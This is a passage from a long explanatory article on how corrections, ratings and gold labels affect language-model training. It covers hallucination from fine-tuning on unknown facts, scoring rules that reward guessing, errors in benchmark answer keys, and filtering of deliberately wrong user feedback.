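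They trained a multilingual model on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples and scored the results with XCOMET, a model that estimates translation quality on a scale to 100. The pattern fits what the loss functions would predict:

| Training on translators' corrections | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT on the corrected versions | 97.01 | 93.55 |
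| Preference training on the pairs | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| SFT, then preference training with an added SFT term | 97.57 | 94.76 |

The untrained model was decent at German, and training on pairs worked as well as SFT in that language. In Russian, it often translated its own instructions instead of the text it was given. Preference training only reorders answers relative to each other, so it couldn't do much for a model that rarely produced a good translation. SFT taught the model to produce good translations, and training on pairs then added about a point. Berger and colleagues did not test training on ratings, but they cite earlier work in which five-point ratings of translations were more reliable than choices between two, so the quality of feedback called "ratings" can vary considerably.

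### Partial and outdated corrections

Users often stop editing once a draft is good enough. Misra and colleagues worked out what this does to training. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over answers, $q\circ\pi$ the distribution after users have edited them, and $\pi^*$ the ideal one. Suppose that an edit has at least a probability $p$ of producing the best possible answer. Then, under their assumptions about how users edit,

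$$\big\| q\circ\pi - \pi^* \big\| \;\le\; (1-p)\,\big\| \pi - \pi^* \big\|,$$

where the bars measure how far apart two distributions are. If $p$ is 0.3, a round of edits closes at least 30% of the distance to the ideal. SFT copies the edited answers, so it can inherit the remaining 70%, and more data of the same kind won't help. Their guarantee for DPO has no such term, because DPO needs only the direction of the edit. It has a different requirement, that the data cover the relevant range of answers well enough.

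To test this, one language model played the user and edited another's drafts. The simulated user had hidden tastes, such as bullet points or second-person narration, and applied either all or only some of them when editing. The score is the amount of editing that the trained model's drafts still needed, as a share of their length. For summaries, the untrained model scored 0.95. After thorough edits, SFT lowered this to 0.54, while DPO raised it to 1.08. After partial edits, SFT barely helped (0.93) and DPO did somewhat better (0.83), although the SFT result varied a lot between runs. For emails, DPO did better than SFT after both kinds of edits. Adding the two losses together worked far better than either alone on summaries, scoring 0.21 after thorough edits and 0.36 after partial ones, but not on emails.

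So the same corrections can look excellent or useless depending on the loss function, which makes it hard to give a single verdict on corrections versus ratings. The experiment also tested only style. A drop in editing means that the drafts matched the simulated user's taste, but doesn't show whether they were true.

Corrections can also go out of date. Editors change only what they must, so a correction keeps most of the wording of the system that wrote the draft. This makes comparing the draft with its correction informative, but it also ties the correction's quality to that of the system. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, which had human corrections of translations from its older systems and wanted to improve a much stronger model with 120 billion parameters. In most respects, the corrected old translations were worse than what the new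 model wrote unaided.

They measured the share of Hindi translations that passed seven quality checks at once. SFT on 24,000 old corrections raised it by 1.8 points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4. The method that worked does not imitate the corrections at all. It builds on APO-down, another objective from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

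This makes both answers less likely, and the worse one more so. It reverses APO-zero's ranking of the two Curie cases, giving $-0.11$ when the correction becomes more likely and $-0.35$ when both answers become less likely. Lowering both is a poor way to use a true correction of a wrong date, but it is reasonable when the model can already do better than either version. Dhaipule and colleagues added a penalty for making the new model's own translation less likely, and a limit on how far each token's distribution can move. The share of translations passing all seven checks then rose by 14.9 points, and by 13.8 points when professional translators did the checking.

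However, almost all of that gain was in style and fluency. The share of translations that passed the accuracy check, which covers mistranslations, additions and omissions, fell by 5.4 points according to the automatic judge and by 3.5 points according to the translators. SFT had raised accuracy by 1.5 points, though its overall effect was small. The researchers had filtered the Hindi data to keep corrections that made the language more conversational or fixed the punctuation, so the model learned from people's style corrections and lost some accuracy. For Turkish they kept every correction, and accuracy rose by 1.0 point.

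## Can a true correction make a model less accurate?

Amazon's translation model lost accuracy after training on corrections that were mostly about style. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that even training on true answers can lead a model to make things up.

### Schulman's argument

In Schulman's account, a pretrained model stores facts, and fine-tuning changes how it uses them. Suppose the training data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". If the model has already stored this fact, it learns to answer from its stored facts. The data might also include a question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the model hasn't stored that title, the same training teaches it to guess. The labeler isn't at fault, because they usually can't tell which facts the model has stored.

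Yoav Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* how a true correction can make a model less accurate. His argument applies only to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, not to tasks like summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. If the model doesn't know the answer, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make it memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. The training can also generalize, in which case the model learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers.

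Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let $x$ be what an expert writes and $h$ the information that the expert has and the model lacks. A model that imitates the expert as well as it can will produce

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

This is the same as picking $h$ at random from the model's own guesses and then writing as confidently as someone who had looked it up. Conversely, if the expert lacks information that the model has, imitation trains the model to leave that information out.

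### One known fact and one unknown fact

Suppose a model gives 1903 as the year of Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize with probability 0.9. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, it replies "I don't know" half the time and otherwise names one of 365 dates at random.

At the start of SFT, the loss is 6.59 on the true birthday and 0.11 on the Curie question. Memorizing the date would lower the loss only on the birthday question. If the model stops answering "I don't know", the probability of every date doubles. This lowers the loss by 0.69 for this birthday and for every other unknown birthday in the training data, but the model's guesses will still be right only one time in 365.

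In the next example, the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. The table shows the average score under three scoring rules.

| Score for right / wrong / "I don't know" | Answering "1903" | Guessing the birthday | Saying "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 / −3 / 0 | +1.50 | −2.99 | 0 |
| +2 / −3 / −3 | +1.50 | −2.99 | −3 |
| +1 / 0 / 0 | +0.90 | +0.003 | 0 |

Under the top rule, the model does best by answering the Curie question and abstaining on the birthday. It should answer whenever its chance $p$ of being right is above 60%, because that is when $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$. Under the other two rules, a wild guess scores slightly better on average than abstaining. So reinforcement learning discourages wild guesses only if the scoring makes abstaining worthwhile.

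Goldberg adds that a model can't be rewarded for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so some SFT on examples of abstaining may have to come first. A reward that is too large could also make the model abstain all the time.

The remedy also needs a scorer who knows the truth. Schulman acknowledged that labelers often lack the information to verify a claim, and said human approval tracks "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model at the time learned from rankings, which don't record how much better one answer is than another. His argument therefore supports checked rewards over SFT, but it supports RLHF as companies usually practice it much less, and thumbs-up ratings hardly at all.

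Several readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. They asked why the model wouldn't learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining, if fine-tuning can change all of its parameters.

### Training on facts new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions whose answers were all gold labels from the public database Wikidata. They varied only how many of the facts were new to the model.

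To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with 10 different sets of worked examples, recording its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as "unknown" if none of these answers was right, which was true of 36% of the data. They classed the other facts as "highly known" if the model's top answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if it was never right but a random sample sometimes was.

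The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its score on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. When the researchers stopped training at that peak, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done almost no harm by then, since deleting them from the data left accuracy nearly unchanged.

The harm came with longer training. After 50 passes, the model could recite every training answer but did worse on questions it hadn't seen. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship across all their training runs:

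$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes, which is almost exactly the predicted drop. The damage also spread to types of question that were absent from the training data, although the coefficient there was smaller, at −3.0.

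The skeptical readers were partly right, since the model can learn new facts by fine-tuning. But learning them can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. When every training fact was unknown to the model, its accuracy on "highly known" questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Schulman predicted that the model would assert things it doesn't know, but in this last result it lost answers it used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues think it learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge. Another possible explanation is a finding by Sun and colleagues, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that had just learned "Solo" as the title of one film might start giving it as the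 title of others. Plain forgetting could also contribute, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a formal "forgetting law".

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". They report accuracy only on the questions the model answered, but their figures imply the following split across all test questions.

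| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Training on the relabeled data cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also cut right answers by 4 to 7 points. The model became more accurate on the questions it attempted, where the share of right answers rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but less accurate across all questions. Relabeling also nearly stopped the decline from longer training, but this doesn't settle which explanation is correct, because relabeling both taught the model to abstain and removed every new fact that could have affected other answers.

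### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's prediction about unknown facts more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They suspected that a model responds to an unfamiliar question with the kind of answer that was paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. If the model can't work out each of those answers during training, it can still lower its loss by learning the best blind guess for all of them, much as in the birthday example.

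The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. The right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On familiar test questions, the trained model tended to predict the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

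A further experiment compared three versions of training data for trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the training data answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model instead abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The third version had just as many "I don't know" answers but placed them at random, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. "I don't know" answers therefore help only when they are attached to questions that are unfamiliar to the model. A labeler who writes "I don't know" based on their own ignorance, rather than the model's, places some of these answers more or less at random.

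Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues used the top two scoring rules from the table above, which differ only in the score for abstaining. The model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0, and increasingly guessed when it scored −3. This is good evidence that rewards can teach a model to abstain, or to guess if they are badly chosen.

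### Human answers and the model's own

Real training data contains long answers that mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied such answers in *FLAME* by having models write short biographies. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits each one into single claims and gives the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

Before fine-tuning Llama 2 7B in a pilot, researchers let it consult retrieved documents, which made the biographies it wrote much more accurate. They then fine-tuned the model on those biographies without giving it the documents.

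| Version of Llama 2 7B | Claims supported | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with documents to consult | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, its own more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
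| DPO, biographies written with documents over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The SFT gap is only about two points, but the drop in the bottom row is much larger. Each pair there ranks a more accurate answer above the model's own, as in training on corrections, yet supported claims fell by 15.6 percentage points from the untrained model. Unknown facts may not account for the whole drop, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that DPO did damage when the better answers were newly written rather than lightly edited. Training on minimal corrections of the same biographies would have helped to separate the two causes.

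The main experiment used the much larger Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. Before fine-tuning, with five worked examples in its prompt, the model wrote biographies that averaged 15.3 true claims and 13.5 false ones. After SFT on the human answers, they averaged 21.1 true and 26.8 false, and the FActScore fell from 53.1 to 44.7. On average, the biographies gained more than two false claims for each additional true one. Longer answers are part of the problem, along with unfamiliar facts.

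Lin and colleagues then kept the human answers for prompts such as stories, but replaced those for factual prompts with answers written by the untrained model, which nobody checked. Yet the FActScore recovered to 49.5, and a model judge rated the answers about as highly as before. On two other sets of factual prompts, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on one and was essentially unchanged on the other (54.4 against 54.2). It seems that human answers can reduce accuracy, at least on biographies, but this is not a general rule.

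### Rewards for true claims

Both groups also trained models with rewards for factual accuracy. These rewards are more like ratings than corrections, except that a person or an automated system has checked them.

Lin and colleagues split each answer into claims, checked the claims against retrieved documents, and used the share the documents supported to choose a better and a worse answer for DPO. They added these factuality pairs to ordinary pairs that a model had judged for how well they followed instructions. Training on the ordinary pairs alone gave biographies with 24.6 true claims and 35.0 false ones. Changing the SFT data and adding the factuality pairs gave 25.9 true claims and 28.5 false ones, and answers to general prompts were no worse. Training the original SFT model on factuality pairs alone cut false claims further, to 23.9, but true claims fell to 19.8 and the model followed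 instructions less well.

Kang and colleagues studied the effect of a reward model lacking the facts. They used FActScore to label sample answers, with +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one, and trained two reward models based on Llama 2 7B. One learned from answers by OpenAI's stronger GPT-3.5, and the other from answers by Llama 2 7B itself. FActScore labeled both sets of answers, so the difference between them was which model wrote them.

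GPT-3.5 often gets obscure facts right, so the first reward model was trained on high scores for claims it couldn't assess, and it learned to score unfamiliar claims too highly. Llama is usually wrong when it writes about unfamiliar subjects, so the second reward model learned to give such claims low scores. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of claims in biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second and 47% after SFT alone. For plots of films and books, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%. Ratings can therefore cause a problem like the one Schulman described. Correctly labeling a claim as true may teach a reward model to reward confident invention if the model can't recognize that the claim is true.

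### The InstructGPT ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which Schulman co-wrote, contains an awkward piece of evidence. The paper introduced InstructGPT, which OpenAI built by training GPT-3 on labelers' written answers and then on their rankings. Its often-quoted result is that InstructGPT hallucinated 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the same chart shows that labelers found hallucinations less often in the output of a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the written answers than in that of the RLHF models.

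One commenter on Goldberg's post pointed this out and called the new claim that SFT causes hallucinations "handwavy". Another replied that the chart pools models of several sizes, and that the SFT model leads only at the largest size.

The ratings are evidence against a simple claim that RLHF reduces hallucination compared with SFT, but they provide little evidence about Schulman's mechanism. Labelers were rating tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from a supplied text and anything the model adds counts as a hallucination. Goldberg's argument excludes these tasks because the model doesn't need to have stored the facts beforehand. Answer length may also have affected the ratings. In a separate test of toxic language, the researchers suggest that the SFT model's answers may have been very short, and a short summary has less room for invented details.

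On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the RLHF models were slightly but significantly more truthful than GPT-3. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, they tended to do so, while GPT-3 was worse at this. That fits the idea that feedback can teach a model to abstain, but GPT-3 was trained on neither the rankings nor the written answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

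The labelers also had instructions to reward humility, which the researchers suspect led to excessive hedging. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

### Tests that reward guessing

Models commonly lack facts, and more pretraining will not eliminate the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to some errors even if every sentence in the data is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Roughly, a model's error rate when writing statements is at least twice what it would be when classifying statements as valid or invalid.

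Birthdays are a clear case, because no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Further training could teach models to admit ignorance in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", as in the bottom row of the scoring table. Under this scoring, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison.

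In results from Gekhman and colleagues, the model trained on true answers has higher plain accuracy than the one trained to abstain, 43.0 to 36.3. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the order, to −14.0 against +13.9. A company that chose between them by a standard accuracy score would pick the model that made more than twice as many false statements.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily solve this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) looks at WildBench, which grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" should apparently score lower than a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

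### How to correct an answer when the model lacks the fact

The evidence best supports correcting the model on facts it half knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on "highly known" facts and another only on "maybe known" ones. Overall accuracy was 40.5% for the first and 43.6% for the second, because the second did much better on "maybe known" test questions (69.9% against 60.1%). Training the second model for fifty passes through the data barely reduced its accuracy. For these facts, the correction should just state the right answer, such as "1903" when that is the correct date and the model says 1903 in some attempts and 1911 in others.

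Choosing a correction is harder when the model never produces the right answer. "I don't know" suits a question with a one-word answer, but in a longer answer it would discard everything the model would get right. A better correction removes the doubtful details and keeps the rest. Kang and colleagues give the example of the film *The Whales of August*, which their SFT model set in a fictional town called Eastport. The model trained with more cautious rewards wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. They note that collecting such answers from people could be expensive, because the writer has to know which details are unfamiliar to the model. Rewards avoid this because the model learns during training which claims it tends to get wrong.

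A hedge or an admission of ignorance also suits only the model it was written for. A later model may have learned the answer, and training it on the old "I don't know" would teach it to withhold that answer. Goldberg expects the same problem when developers train one model on another's answers, since the two will have learned different facts. Anyone who stores such corrections should therefore also store the true answer, and test each new model before deciding which of the two to train it on.

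Supplying a source when the model answers looks like a much safer way to add knowledge than training the model on the fact. In the pilot by Lin and colleagues, giving the model documents raised the share of supported claims from 39.1% to 55.4%, while SFT on biographies generated with those documents lowered it to 35.7%. This also helps explain why corrected search queries and passages worked so well in the FITS chatbots. Stopping training early limits the damage from new facts, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned them.

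However, GPT-4-turbo's light revisions clearly improved Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, perhaps by adding facts that Llama lacked. The gain may instead have come from facts that Llama could already produce in some of its attempts, but nobody measured which facts those were.

A model can also learn from a true correction without being trained to copy it. Goldberg suggests having the model write its own answer and using a second model to compare that answer with the human correction. A model that doesn't know the fact then gets a low score for inventing one and, if the scoring allows for it, a better score for saying so.

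## What makes a correction a gold label, and what if it is wrong?

Goldberg's suggestion of comparing a model's answer with a human correction works only if the correction is true. Researchers often call such corrections "gold". A gold label is a label or answer that researchers treat as true in training and evaluation, whether or not anyone has verified it, so even a typing mistake can be one.

### What "gold" meant in chatbot research

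Xu and colleagues used "gold response" to mean whatever reply one crowdworker wrote as a better alternative. The crowdworkers who reviewed the conversations also rated how well each worker's messages had guided the chatbot, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the chatbot completed the task and 3.5 when it didn't. However, a worker could score well while supplying a wrong date.

Shi and colleagues illustrate a "gold correction" with a chat about fruit in which the chatbot abruptly changes the subject. The correction is "I like watermelons too! They tastes great in drinks." It has a grammatical mistake and contains no fact that anyone could look up. Taken literally, it is also false, since a chatbot has never tasted a watermelon. It is still a good correction because it returns to the subject. But it expresses a taste, and a developer who pools it with corrections of dates can't use the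 label "gold" to tell the two kinds apart. The difference matters because style corrections made Amazon's translation model somewhat less accurate.

Researchers still reuse labels without rechecking them. Annotators for *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, audited 150 items and passed 149. They assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended design. This is a sensible way to audit the design, but it doesn't show how many of the facts are true.

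### Ways of checking a label

The cheapest way to check a correction is to hire a second labeler, who will catch slips but may share the first one's misconceptions. Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had annotators recheck questions from the MMLU exam. For five subjects, they used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement about whether a question was faulty. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 1.0 for formal logic, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality.

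Even experts disagree about which answers are correct. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test frontier models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the benchmark's answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counts as disagreement. The apparent quality of these gold labels therefore depends partly on how reviewers' votes are counted.

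A cited source lets others repeat the check, but the source must be right and copied correctly. Gema and colleagues suspect that many wrong virology answers in MMLU came from software that garbled a textbook. Sources can also conflict. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, one website supported MMLU's answer, but Transparency International's data contradicted it.

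Checking an answer by computation, where possible, removes much of the judgment, but the question itself may be incomplete. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the energy of a magnetic system that didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Automatic comparison can also fail. For a question about the tension in a rope, a model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ where the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero. A formal proof checker avoids this kind of mistake, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

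Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used several of these checks to review all of HLE. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times each, and in-house experts then made a cautious final decision. Only 668 questions entered the "gold" subset unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed fixes for the repairable questions before a final review, which yielded 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the experts disagreed or the answer depended on knowledge they didn't have. Here "gold" does mean that the answers were verified, but training sets are rarely checked this thoroughly.

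### When correcting makes answers worse

Labelers who correct answers will sometimes "fix" one that was already right. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right to begin with, $f$ the share of right answers that labelers wrongly change, $s$ the share of errors they spot, and $g$ the share of spotted errors they fix properly. After correction, the share of right answers is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,s\,g.$$

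Correcting therefore helps only if $(1-a)\,s\,g > a f$. The table shows two invented cases, per 100 answers. In both, labelers spoil 5% of right answers. They spot 70% of the weak model's errors and fix 80% of those. The strong model's errors are harder, so labelers spot 40% and fix half of those.

| Per 100 answers | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before correction | 60 | 95 |
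| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 4.75 |
| Errors fixed | 22.4 | 1 |
| Errors replaced by other errors | 5.6 | 1 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 3 |
| Right after correction | 79.4 | 91.25 |

The same labelers help the weak model a great deal and harm the strong one. Part of the reason is that the strong model's errors are harder to spot, but the harm doesn't depend on it. If the labelers were as good with the strong model's errors as with the weak model's, the result would be 93.05, still below 95. There is just much less left to fix and much more to spoil. Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives a break-even point of

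$$a = \frac{sg}{sg+f},$$

which is about 92% with the labelers' skill on the weak model and 80% with their skill on the strong one.

The picture is bleaker for a developer who trains only on the answers that labelers changed. For the weak model, 72% of the changes are improvements. For the strong model it is 15%, and in 70% of the changes a false answer replaces a true one. In preference training, each of those becomes a pair with the false answer marked as better, so training actively favors it over the true one. (If the developer also trains on the unchanged answers, the spoiled ones are a much smaller share of the data.)

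A second labeler who reviews every change could prevent most of this harm. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of good fixes and 20% of the changes that make a right answer wrong. Then 94.95% of the strong model's answers would be right after correction, so the corrections would do almost no harm, but no good either. The result would be worse if the reviewer rejected more of the good fixes.

The formula treats every answer as either right or wrong, which suits dates better than essays, and it measures the accuracy of the labels rather than of the model trained on them. But it does show that $f$ is the main concern once a model is good, and some evidence suggests that $f$ is well above zero even for experts.

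### What audits of answer keys found

People usually take more care with benchmark answer keys than with training corrections, so the corrections probably contain more errors. Auditing an answer key also isolates the effect of checking, because the question and answer format stay the same.

Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam is faulty. In virology they found faults in 57% of the questions, and in roughly a third of the questions the answer key was wrong. According to the key for one question, sending the American army to West Africa was the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In formal logic, the key for one question marked $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as right and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, although the two mean the same thing.

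HLE's questions are far harder to check. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that a 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organization, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were misleading or contradicted published research. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on their revised version of HLE, average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. It rose by 30 to 40 points on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong.

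Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks, most of them made by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In 194 cases the question or the answer key was wrong, and in another 95 the grader had rejected a right answer. Only 19 were model mistakes. On the physics part of HLE, the physicists threw out 86 of 202 questions. They checked only questions that the model failed on every attempt, so the rest may contain more faults. The physicists saw the model's answers along with the key, and a persuasive wrong answer could have swayed some of them, but I would be surprised if that explained more than a small part of the result.

 

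As a model improves, a larger share of its disagreements with the answer key come from errors in the key. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong and the model's mistakes are independent of the key's. A model that is right 60% of the time would be right in about 13% of its disagreements with the key, compared with about 66% for a model that is right 95% of the time. A labeler who sides with the key by default would therefore usually be right when checking the weaker model's disagreements, but not the stronger model's.

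Looking at where models disagree with the answer key is also a quick way to find faulty questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, rechecked 40 of its 380 questions: 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that almost none had. It withdrew 21 of the 40, mostly for revision. At least one of those must have been a question on which every model matched the key, so agreement with the key doesn't guarantee that a question is sound either.

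The clearest case of experts being wrong comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists. Each problem would take a world expert about a day or less. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems that it had in fact solved. The researchers went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

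Using the original solutions as corrections would have trained the model to replace right answers with wrong ones. The labelers were not careless, and the researchers had converted symbolic answers into numbers that a program could compare, but the program could detect only that the answers differed. After the final runs, an automated analysis still found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers adjusted the answer key to allow for the models' choices.

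### What wrong labels do to a model

If 10% of a model's training labels are wrong, the model won't necessarily be wrong 10% of the time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies strong models trained on weaker models' labels, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The strong model can be more accurate than the weak one that supplied its labels. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), though, early work on this approach left a persistent gap between these strong models and models trained on true labels.

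The damage from label errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. In a synthetic experiment, the 2023 researchers compared weak labels with random errors, weak labels with errors the strong model could easily reproduce, and a mixture of the two. The type of error strongly affected how well the strong model generalized. For example, if labelers got some Nobel Prize dates wrong and their wrong years were scattered at random, the model would have no rule to learn, and the true year would still be the best prediction. But if they always gave the later date for anyone who won twice, the model could learn that rule and apply it to winners no labeler mentioned.

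According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), the student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. For example, a model that treats two phrasings of the Curie question alike can't learn "1911" for one and "1903" for the other. If most phrasings have the right label, the model learns that label. This protection presumably weakens with long training, since a large model can eventually memorize each label separately, as Gekhman and colleagues' model did over 50 passes.

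Encouragingly, a 2023 study found that the strongest student models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did. But most of those mistakes came from small language models, and human mistakes may have a different structure. People share misconceptions, and a model can learn a shared misconception as a rule. Some models may already have learned wrong gold labels. In MMLU's professional law and formal logic questions, Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest that the models had memorized the key during pretraining, although some of the faults were in the wording, and the key's answer could still be guessed.

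More recent work mostly tries not to learn from every label equally. *Trust Functions* trains a small network on a model's internal activations to predict which weak labels are right, partly because confidently wrong labels can destabilize training when the test questions differ from the training ones. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful labels from noisy biological reasoning data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) is about choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits from it, since the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from. All this work concerns labels from weak models, and we can only guess how far it applies to paragraphs that people have rewritten.

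### Helpers and trolls

Labelers make mistakes, and some members of the public mislead a model on purpose. Xu and colleagues warned that users could teach a chatbot misinformation. In a separate study at Meta, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 examples from simulated users who each supplied about ten. "Helpers" labeled everything correctly, while "trolls" flipped 80% of their labels. All users gave the same form of feedback, a single safe-or-unsafe label, so the experiment tests the effects of the feedback's source and filtering.

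The filters don't require labels already known to be correct. The researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the held-out part. They could then drop each label that didn't match the model's prediction, every label from a user whose labels failed to match too often, or both. The table gives error rates when half the users are trolls. With helpers only, the error rate was 4%.

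| Filter | Trolls who flip labels | Lazy trolls, who label at random | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Drop both | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 6% | 5% |

A user's record helps because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. A softer version of the filter makes this explicit. If $t(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the user's label on message $x$, and $\bar t$ is the average for that user's other labels, the label's trust score is

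$$\alpha\,t(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar t.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the model gives a label a probability of only 0.3, the label scores 0.6 when the user's other labels average 0.9. It scores 0.25 when they average 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. This filter identified poor-quality messages better than one that scored each message alone, in a test on 527 messages that real people sent to BlenderBot 3.

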